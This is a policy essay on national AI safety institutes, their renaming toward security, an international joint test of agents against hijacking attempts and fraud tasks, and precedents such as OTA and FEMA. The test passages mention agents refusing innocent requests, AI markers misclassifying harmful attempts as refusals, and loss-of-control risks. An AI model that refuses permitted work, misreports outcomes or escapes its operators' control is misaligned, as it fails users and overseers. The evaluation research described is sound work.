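Most countries with an AI safety institute have kept "safety" in its name. Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea all use the word, and Australia chose it for a new institute in November 2025, after Britain and the United States had both dropped it. Judging by names alone, the turn toward security and innovation is limited to those two countries.

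The table describes seven national bodies, including a French one that never had "safety" in its English name. Their governments created them by announcement, as Britain and the United States did, and South Korea later wrote its institute into law. The few published budgets are much smaller than the British institute's £66 million a year. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million.

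| Country | Founded | Host | Stated purpose | Example of work, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Develop methods and standards for testing AI safety | Checked results in a joint test of AI agents |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Fill gaps in the science of AI safety | Led tests of models in ten languages |
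| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | Study the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them | Guidance on what evaluators should publish |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Study and evaluate AI risks | Measured how a model's size affects its safety as an agent |
| France | January 2025 | Partnership of existing state bodies | Analyze risks to national security, support regulation, test models | Guidance on testing with limited resources |
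| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government program | Safety research suited to India's languages and society | No part in the international joint tests |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry | Monitor and test new AI systems and share findings | Hacking tests in a joint exercise, before the institute existed |

Most of this work is about how to test well or everyday harms, so an institute can keep its name and purpose for years without doing much about catastrophic risk. Singapore's language tests covered five categories of harm, including privacy and violent crime, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

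Canada's guidance is relevant to that risk. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about what they tested and how. It wants them to withhold only material that could help an attacker or spoil future tests, such as questions about chemical weapons or details of a jailbreak. The American center could follow this advice and still publish its main findings on American models.

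### South Korea: a law and six testers

South Korea's institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act, which combined 19 bills according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took effect on 22 January 2026. It makes the science ministry responsible for an institute that researches and analyzes AI safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A Korean minister who wanted to change the institute's purpose would therefore be constrained by statute, unlike Peter Kyle or Howard Lutnick.

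However, the law itself aims to protect human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness", according to the opening article in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) wrote that it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" when preparing to apply the act.

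South Korea's act imposes safety duties on developers of frontier models. Officials called these duties a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, but that is doubtful because the EU's duties on systemic risk had begun more than five months earlier. A company can be fined for refusing a government inspection, but the ministry has promised a year's grace before imposing any fines, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

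The institute's authority is less clear. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged legislators to amend the act so that the institute could test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish the results. These activities would make its work most useful to the public, but a law that only requires an institute to study risks doesn't guarantee any of them.

The bigger problem is capacity. The institute had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The British institute advertises "over 100" technical staff, so the newspaper may have included other jobs in its figure of 200. But even 100 would be more than 16 times the Korean number. South Korea also trailed Britain, the United States and Japan in budget and computing power.

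Those six people test Korean and foreign models at the institute's offices in Seongnam, near Seoul. They look for dangerous abilities in hacking and national security, and for risks from agents that act on their own, 정 (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The Korean institute therefore works on a risk that Lutnick left off the American center's list, though with very few people.

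*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the country's national AI strategy committee decided on 6 November 2026 that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defense and security are an exception. The act doesn't cover them, and they will get separate legislation. Amendments could give the institute the authority that ITIF wanted. But if the security law establishes separate testers, they could take over some of the work on severe risks, much as the NSA did in Washington.

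### France: security from the start

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle renamed the British institute. The English name makes France look like the first country to turn toward security. That impression is partly due to translation, because French speakers often use *sécurité* for both safety and security. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, for example, has *sécurité* in its French name.

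The way France organized the institute is better evidence of its priorities, because it put officials responsible for security and for growth in charge from the first day. The government joined its cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms, without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's office for defense and national security coordinates them together with the economy ministry's business directorate.

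INESIA hasn't drifted in the sense used for the other institutes, because it began with a focus close to the one the British institute later adopted. Critics therefore can't hold France to an earlier, broader promise. INESIA's remit covers threats to national security, which would include catastrophic risks from AI-assisted attacks. Whether it also covers loss of control depends on how broadly officials interpret "security".

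INESIA's guidance on limited resources suits a small institute. According to UK AISI, it advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It then advises them to run quick tests and to test further only if these turn up a signal. However, some abilities don't show up in quick tests, so an evaluator who stops early could report that a dangerous model is harmless.

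### The network before its renaming

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some had no institute yet and sent another government office. The United States was the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), and its first topics were AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

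In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that "aim to advance AI safety" and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. The members planned to share research, develop common ways to test models, agree on how to interpret the results, and include countries at every level of development. The statement was not binding, since it qualified most of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

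The network's most concrete work has been three joint tests. The third, published in July 2025, is the most relevant to today's models because it examined agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this third test.

Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Staff gave two unnamed models, one large and closed and one smaller and open, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, such as a pretend email account, so that nothing they did could hurt anyone. There were three kinds of task:

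- a plainly malicious request, such as finding a fake passport
- an innocent request, combined with an attempt to hijack the agent
- an innocent request that was easy to mishandle, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password

People who knew each language then marked every attempt as a pass or fail. Two other AI models marked the same attempts to test whether AI could do the marking.

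The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. The best scores in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99%, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request, and sometimes if it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. The scores therefore reflect both safety and competence, and a more capable agent might pass more often without being any safer.

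The AI markers were unreliable. Their marks differed from people's on 15% to 41% of attempts, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. One marker's output noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still classed the attempt as an "outright refusal". The markers did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This matters for catastrophic risk as well as fraud, because institutes increasingly use AI to mark more tests than people can read.

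Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking challenges, ten times each, and varied the settings to see which affected the results. Most had little effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped, even though one model had reached the limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges. But about half of the 79 easier challenges were solved on some attempts and not on others, so a tester who tried each of these once could easily have misjudged what the model could do. The fraud tests ran each model only once per language, which is another reason to treat their scores as approximate.

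The exercise did not test for biological weapons or loss of control, and the participants cared more about methods than results. It was indirectly useful for addressing catastrophic risk because it showed institutes which testing shortcuts they can't trust.

It also showed how few members can test a model without help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) compared members' documented roles in all three exercises and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking system. Hindi and Telugu were among the languages tested, although India isn't a member. The public reports may leave out some contributions, and Canada may have chosen its role. Still, not all ten members can check a dangerous model independently, and few of them could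 take over the work of Britain's institute if it closed.

### A new name, and what it bought

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members confirmed the network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reasons for the change as the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep up with AI, but does not identify who proposed it. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus".

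Some of the evidence points to a retreat from safety. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old name and never uses "risk". The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke about trust and the benefits of AI. Early the next year, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed evaluators should state a test's purpose, report enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left open whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. That is surprising, since their governments created the institutes to find out whether models could do serious harm.

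However, the July 2025 exercise showed that the network already focused more on methods than on dangers when it still had "safety" in its name. The new name describes that work quite accurately.

A different explanation is that the members gave up the word "safety" to keep the United States involved. The Trump administration had removed it from the American institute's name six months earlier, and the United States, which had chaired the network, took no part in the third joint test. The report on the second test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), doesn't list the United States as a participant either, although Adan and colleagues count it as one.

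After the renaming, American involvement became more visible. NIST publicized the network's list of agreed practices, and the network's first guide, completed in Seoul in July 2026, builds on a NIST document about evaluation. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership in the network as one of the policies by which Washington still addresses AI safety.

This explanation fits the timing better, but no government has confirmed it. Cooperation had continued under the old name, and the British-led hacking tests in July 2025 used software from the American center. Britain had also renamed its own institute, so it may not have needed much persuading.

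Members have so far received guidance from the network. The Seoul guide, written mostly for independent evaluators, covers how to choose tests, compare results, get a model's best performance and keep proper records. Members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents. However, Adan and colleagues found no joint test after the third. The British and American members assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 without the other eight.

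## Earlier risk agencies that were redirected or closed after political change

AI safety institutes are only a few years old, so their history is too short to show how a risk agency fares over decades of elections. Three older American bodies provide more evidence. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. In 2003, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of a new department whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. A White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022 had no staff by mid-2025.

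The table also includes a team that has lasted, because a list of only failures would make decline look inevitable. The team is part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Body | How it began | What politicians changed | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Act of Congress, 1972 | Congress ended its funding | None, though GAO slowly took up similar work |
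| FEMA | Presidential reorganization, 1979 | Congress moved it into the Department of Homeland Security | Reform law, 2006 |
| White House pandemic staff | Presidential decision after the 2014 Ebola outbreak | The national security adviser merged it with two other teams in 2018 | New directorate in 2021 and a permanent office in law in 2022 |
| GAO's technology team | Instructions attached to GAO's budget, from 2001 | Very little | Not needed |

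### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because many members felt unable to question the president's experts. During the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the law required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The British government gave its AI institute a similar job in 2023, when it asked the institute to minimize surprise.

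OTA had much stronger legal protection than the British or American AI institute. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policies and appointed its director for up to six years. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to supply any information OTA requested.

OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, about twice what the American AI center receives now, before adjusting for inflation. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, but the office also hired many contractors. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects including energy, health care and national security.

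The most common complaint, even among supporters, was that OTA was too slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had sometimes already made its decision. Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later defended OTA's report on the shield, saying the agency had recognized and reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

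Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that their leaders soon announced a plan to eliminate the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and that a Senate Republican committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the House bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said other agencies did the same thing. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the closure "part of a largely symbolic cost-savings effort".

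Members of both parties tried to save the office. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired its board, proposed cutting 50 of the office's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget, and moving the rest to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the transfer never happened. Houghton paid tribute to the office that September in *In Memoriam* (1995). Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, and the money ran out in February 1996.

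Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still has a legal purpose, a board, and the power to demand information, though the board has no members and nobody can use the power. Because OTA's opponents closed it by winning a budget vote, its supporters have since had to win one to reopen it. The House approved $6 million for this in its spending bill for 2020, but the final law provided nothing.

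The promised replacements were slow to appear. Congress at first asked the National Academies, which are independent scientific bodies, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the Academies usually recommend what Congress should do, whereas OTA set out the options and left the choice to members. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, seven years after the vote to close OTA.

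### FEMA's move into a security department

The closest precedent for turning an AI safety institute into a security body is FEMA, which became part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. A department built to stop attackers may neglect dangers that no attacker causes, such as hurricanes, earthquakes, and AI systems that escape their operators' control.

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining disaster programs under a reorganization plan. Its job was to help state and local governments prepare for and respond to disasters. Before it moved into the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA had about 2,600 full-time employees and 2,400 reservists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Agency Funding for Homeland Security and Other Activities*. More than half of its money usually went to disaster relief.

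The attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Most of FEMA's work went to a single directorate. The main exception was terrorism preparedness, which the act assigned to another part of the department, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security* explains. State officials therefore had to plan for a bombing with one federal office and a flood with another, though many of the same firefighters and ambulance crews would respond to both.

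In January 2003 GAO reported that FEMA had made progress in recent years, but listed effective coordination of preparedness and response among the challenges it would face in the new Department of Homeland Security. In July 2005 the department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a new part of the department. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast the next month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*.

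The department's grants are the clearest sign of its priorities. GAO later reported that the department had awarded $20.3 billion through four of its largest preparedness programs, for states, cities, ports and transit systems. All four have the word "security" in their names. But GAO published the figure after the 2006 reform, so it doesn't isolate spending before Katrina. The names are also weak evidence of what the grants paid for, since a radio bought for responding to a terrorist attack works equally well in a flood.

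The evidence on staff and budgets is weaker. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) found that the reorganizations had left FEMA uncertain about the resources it could count on. FEMA lacked the planning tools to cope with shifting resources and the data to show how this uncertainty had affected its daily operations. Without that data, neither the department nor critics who said it had deprived FEMA of resources could show how much damage, if any, had been done.

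### How far the turn to terrorism explains Katrina

Katrina killed more than 1,300 people, and many Americans watched on television as survivors in New Orleans waited days for help. Emergency managers had complained since 2003 that the department was stripping FEMA of authority and resources, partly because of its focus on terrorism. Three days after the storm, the Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* reported that Chertoff had taken charge under a new national response plan. This gave the disaster the high-level attention it would have had before FEMA was downgraded. Mark Ghilarducci, a former California emergency official, accepted that terrorism was a serious threat but thought the government was losing sight of earthquakes and other natural disasters.

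The critics' strongest argument is against separating preparedness from response. People who plan for a disaster with local officials learn who is in charge, which roads flood and where the buses are. Much of that knowledge is hard to use when a storm arrives if the responders work in a different office. GAO had identified this risk before the move, so the criticism wasn't just hindsight.

But several facts limit how much the department can be blamed. Chertoff announced his latest reorganization only a month before Katrina, too late for it to have had much effect. Some observers argued that the federal system would have coped with a smaller storm. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent, so the problem predated the department. And Michael Brown, FEMA's director in 2005, already had little background in disaster work when he joined the agency,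 before the department existed.

FEMA's shift in focus to terrorism probably made its response to Hurricane Katrina worse, though nobody has shown by how much. FEMA would have struggled with a storm like Katrina even as an independent agency. The stronger criticism of the reorganization is that it weakened FEMA's preparation for natural disasters while the Department of Homeland Security concentrated on terrorist attacks, which are less common.

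Congress considered several remedies, and in 2006 GAO set out options that included disbanding FEMA, leaving it in the Department of Homeland Security and making it independent again. That autumn Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which kept FEMA in the department but returned most preparedness work to it. The act barred the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without a new law and required FEMA's head to have knowledge of emergency management. It also required FEMA to build a national system for assessing whether the country could respond to disasters. In March 2007 the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* described FEMA's legal mandate as "expanded".

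These protections address how FEMA lost its functions. The 2006 act limits what a secretary can do to the agency. A law that only described FEMA's purpose would not have stopped Chertoff from moving the preparedness staff. Neither the British institute nor the American AI center has similar protections.

### Pandemic preparedness at the White House

Until 2022, presidents could open and close White House pandemic offices without asking Congress. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office* reports that Barack Obama closed a health security office in 2009. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, he set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* describes the directorate's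 job as preparing the country for outbreaks and leading the response to them.

In May 2018 Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the National Security Council's global health security directorate with teams working on arms control and on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and nobody replaced him. When COVID-19 arrived two years later, Democrats accused Trump of dissolving the pandemic office.

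*No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020) gave the best defense of the change. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, argued that the three subjects overlapped and that the combined team was stronger because its experts could work together. The team had written the 2018 national biodefense strategy and an order to modernize flu vaccines, and had coordinated the American response to an Ebola epidemic in Congo. The National Security Council's staff had grown to nearly 400 people under Obama, which officials of both parties thought was too many. Morrison wrote that later cuts to the council had not reduced the biodefense staff.

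He was defending his own record, but his specific account rebuts the claim that the government had simply fired its pandemic experts. It doesn't address the complaint about seniority. Ziemer had worked full-time on health threats, while the senior official who took over his responsibilities also covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. PolitiFact reported that in November 2019, before COVID-19 was identified, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and experts recommended restoring health security leadership at the council. Another 27 senators took up the issue in February 2020.

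Nobody knows what a separate directorate for global health security would have done differently during COVID-19, so the pandemic doesn't settle the argument. Joe Biden restored one by executive order on his first day in office (Jacobson, 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*), but the next president could have undone that with another order.

Congress tried to prevent this in December 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemics and gives the office many duties, including overseeing drills and coordinating the supply of medicines. The office must report to Congress every two years on biological threats and on gaps in the government's plans. But the law is weak on staffing. It lets the director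 hire "not more than 25" people and sets no minimum, and the president can appoint a director without the Senate's approval. Other agencies may give the director information but don't have to.

The office never reached 25 staff. Time reported in January 2025 that it had 18 and would lose more than half of them by Trump's inauguration. The rest of the Biden staff left later, and Gerald Parker, whom Trump had appointed to lead the office, resigned. The office then stood empty from mid-2025 until July 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Under the law's timetable, one of the reports to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had no staff to write it.

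In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Congo, the administration sent Sara Brenner from the health department to run the office alone. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three other councils were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions". Morrison gave much the same defense in 2020, but he had more to support it because he could name a team and the documents it had written. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later, the White House had not released them. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

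Brenner did not stay in the job full-time for long. On 30 November 2026 she became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Unless she is doing both jobs or someone has replaced her, the pandemic office is empty again.

The White House was right that pandemic work continues elsewhere. The health department has its own preparedness office, ASPR, led by an assistant secretary whose post was created by Congress and requires Senate confirmation. CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reported in July 2026 that a Senate committee had approved Trump's nominee for the post, Sean Kaufman. In October 2026, ASPR announced in *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* that it was recruiting scientists to advise it on outbreaks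 and on biological, chemical and nuclear threats.

This office has practical duties, such as training and deploying medical workers, so an administration that emptied it would soon notice the loss. However, the office can't tell the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security what to do. One former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need someone to "break the tie and say who's in charge". Settling such disputes was the pandemic office's main purpose.

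### How technology assessment survived at GAO

GAO took over much of OTA's work on a smaller scale. In 2001 Congress let it spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which examined the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. Its second assessment, published in 2004, covered the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Congress assigned this work through instructions in the reports that accompany its annual budget and never passed a law giving GAO the job. Yet the work has continued under four presidents (George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden) and through several changes of control in both houses.

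By April 2020 GAO had published only 16 assessments. It had set up a 49-person science and technology team in 2019, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the team has since grown to more than 100. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by the team, along with more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024 alone.

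The team has survived partly because GAO is useful to lawmakers in other ways. It has reported saving taxpayers over $100 for each dollar of its budget, so members who don't care about technology assessment still have a reason to fund the agency. OTA had its own line in the budget, which made it easy to cut. GAO also belongs to Congress, so a president can't rename or redirect it, and the law gives its head a 15-year term.

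GAO was politically cautious too. The Senate appropriations committee's report on the 2005 budget limited new assessments to nationally important subjects that leaders in both houses supported. This made it harder to accuse GAO of working for one party. It probably also helps explain why GAO published so few assessments in its first 18 years of doing them, since leaders in either house could block an awkward one.

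GAO's survival isn't guaranteed. FedScoop reported that the agency recently avoided a proposed 40% budget cut but lost almost 200 employees. In its 2027 budget request, GAO still lists emerging science and technology among its five main areas, but it plans for a workforce 10.2% smaller than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

### Which lessons apply to AI institutes

OTA's closure is a warning for the American center, which is also small and easy to close. A hostile Congress could end its funding without debating whether anyone should test AI models. British ministers could end their institute's funding without a separate vote.

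Politicians argued in 1995, 2018 and 2026 that others were already doing the work. This is sometimes true, and readers can check it by finding out who has taken over each task, how many people they have, and what they have produced. The American center may face the same argument, since Trump's June 2026 order gave the National Security Agency a leading role in testing models for hacking ability. If the center closed, the agency could take over the hacking tests, but the order doesn't assign anyone the center's work on biology or on agents that exceed their instructions.

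FEMA's experience suggests that a security department may neglect dangers that have no perpetrator, which is a reason to worry about the omission of loss of control from the American center's list of risks. But the comparison holds only in part, because terrorism and hurricanes are separate events, whereas the same AI agent can be both a hacker's tool and a danger in itself. Researchers who test whether a model can break into a network learn something about both dangers. The British institute has kept publishing on loss of control under its new name, so a turn to security does not have to lead to the neglect that critics saw at FEMA.

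GAO's success is harder to copy. Britain's Parliament or the US Congress could hire its own AI experts, who would not answer to ministers or presidents and could publish assessments that a government would prefer to suppress. But GAO and OTA mostly needed information from federal agencies, and the 1972 law barred OTA from running laboratories. An AI institute needs computing power and access to unreleased models that belong to private companies. A legislature's experts would get that access only if the companies agreed or a law required it.

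The least reassuring difference is that a government may not be able to repair its work on loss of control after a disaster. Congress strengthened FEMA about a year after Katrina and created the pandemic office almost three years after COVID-19 reached the United States. Both reforms came after many people had died, and the pandemic office had no staff within three years of its creation. A government that weakened its work on loss of control might see no harm for years, because a program that prevents a rare disaster looks much the same as one that does nothing. If the disaster then did lasting damage to society, a reform law would come too late.

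## Whether government institutes displace independent work on catastrophic risk

Independent researchers can keep working on catastrophic risk after a government stops prioritizing it, unless the government's institute has already taken their donors, staff or access to models. Economists call it crowding out when government work in an area causes others to do less of it. If AI safety institutes crowd out independent work, then when an institute turns away from catastrophic risk, the loss is greater than the institute's own research, because fewer people outside government are left to take over.

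Crowding out could happen in four ways:

- Donors decide that the state is paying for the work and give to something else.
- Researchers leave nonprofits and universities for the institute.
- Developers have time for only a few outside testers before a launch, and choose the government's.
- Politicians believe the institute is handling the problem and stop looking for other answers.

An institute can also increase independent work by awarding grants, giving away its software, training people who later join nonprofits, and making the subject respectable enough for universities to take up.

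### How a drifting institute can become a net loss

An institute with a yearly budget G that spends a share s of it on catastrophic risk adds sG to work on that risk. If each pound of its budget displaces c pounds of independent work on the same risk, the institute displaces cG in total, so its net addition is (s − c)G.

A hypothetical institute has a budget of £50 million a year, spends 80% of it on catastrophic risk, and displaces 30p of independent work for every pound of its budget. It therefore adds £40 million of work and displaces £15 million, a net gain of £25 million. The table shows how the net gain could change.

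| Situation | s | c | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New institute | 0.8 | 0.3 | +£25 million |
| Partial drift | 0.5 | 0.3 | +£10 million |
| Severe drift | 0.2 | 0.3 | −£5 million |
| Severe drift, and some donors and staff return to independent groups | 0.2 | 0.1 | +£5 million |
| Severe drift at an institute that attracts independent work | 0.2 | −0.1 | +£15 million |

After severe drift, with c still at 0.3, the institute spends £10 million a year on catastrophic risk, but less total work is done on that risk than if the institute did not exist, and doubling its budget would double this shortfall.

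This result depends on c staying the same while s falls. That could easily happen for a few years, because donors and politicians see an institute's name and budget more readily than its internal accounts. A researcher who left a nonprofit in 2024 also may not return when a minister changes the institute's remit.

An institute's grants to outside researchers are easy to count twice. They are already part of its budget, so they belong in s. They affect c only if they lead others to spend more or less of their own money.

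The expression also doesn't account for quality. If each pound spent at the institute were worth two spent elsewhere, the £5 million loss from severe drift would become a £5 million gain. The institute might well be twice as effective at testing for biological weapons, because a nonprofit can't buy secret knowledge about them, but it might be worse at publishing findings that embarrass a minister.

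The variable s also does not distinguish between risks. An institute could move all its staff from loss of control to hacking without changing s, even if it had earlier hired away most of the independent experts on loss of control. It is also hard to estimate the value of a test that a nonprofit never got to run or a law that nobody proposed.

### Grants and donors' money

The British institute pays for a good deal of outside research. Its largest program, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

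The recipients include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for a year. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, named two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, among the winners.

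The AI Security Institute promised another funding round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A nonprofit that hires people with this money is therefore vulnerable when the institute changes its plans.

The institute's other grants are smaller. It chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids for Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each. Only some of that work concerns catastrophic risk. The Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. Applicants should propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This is the right condition for avoiding crowding out, but it is hard to enforce because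 every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it. The fund also normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit has to cover salaries before the grant money arrives.

Whether the Alignment Project's money is new to AI safety depends on who gave it. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Tactical Opportunities Fund would presumably have spent its contribution on AI safety anyway, so its gift probably moved independent money into a government program without increasing total spending on the field. The institute's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the project's money came from such donors.

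OpenAI's stated reason for its gift suggests that it wanted more independent work. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, said "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. She described the gift as a complement to the company's own research.

No major donor appears to have said publicly that it cut a grant because a government institute existed. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, praises the British and American testers' "excellent work" but points out that they operate voluntarily and have small teams. Founders Pledge raises money for AI safety, so it has an interest in saying that governments haven't done enough. Still, its comments suggest that it doesn't think governments have taken over the work.

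The size of the field also makes a large hidden effect unlikely. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million (roughly £9 million) on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. If the British institute, which has £66 million a year, had a c of 0.3 through donors alone, donors would be withholding about £20 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on those projects. A change that large would probably have left some trace, such as a funder explaining its new strategy, but an effect of £2 million or £3 million could easily go unnoticed.

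Companies' contributions may become a bigger concern. In October 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The maximum is about 35 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. Nobody has shown that independent biosecurity groups would otherwise have received any of these resources, but they now have a very large competitor for the companies' support.

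### Inspect and other shared tools

Inspect, the institute's free testing software, is the best evidence that a government body can make independent work easier. A tester supplies the tasks and a way to mark the answers. Inspect then gives the tasks to the model, over several turns of conversation if necessary, lets it use tools, and can have a second model mark the answers. Without a shared program, each small group would have to write its own software before testing anything, and then maintain it.

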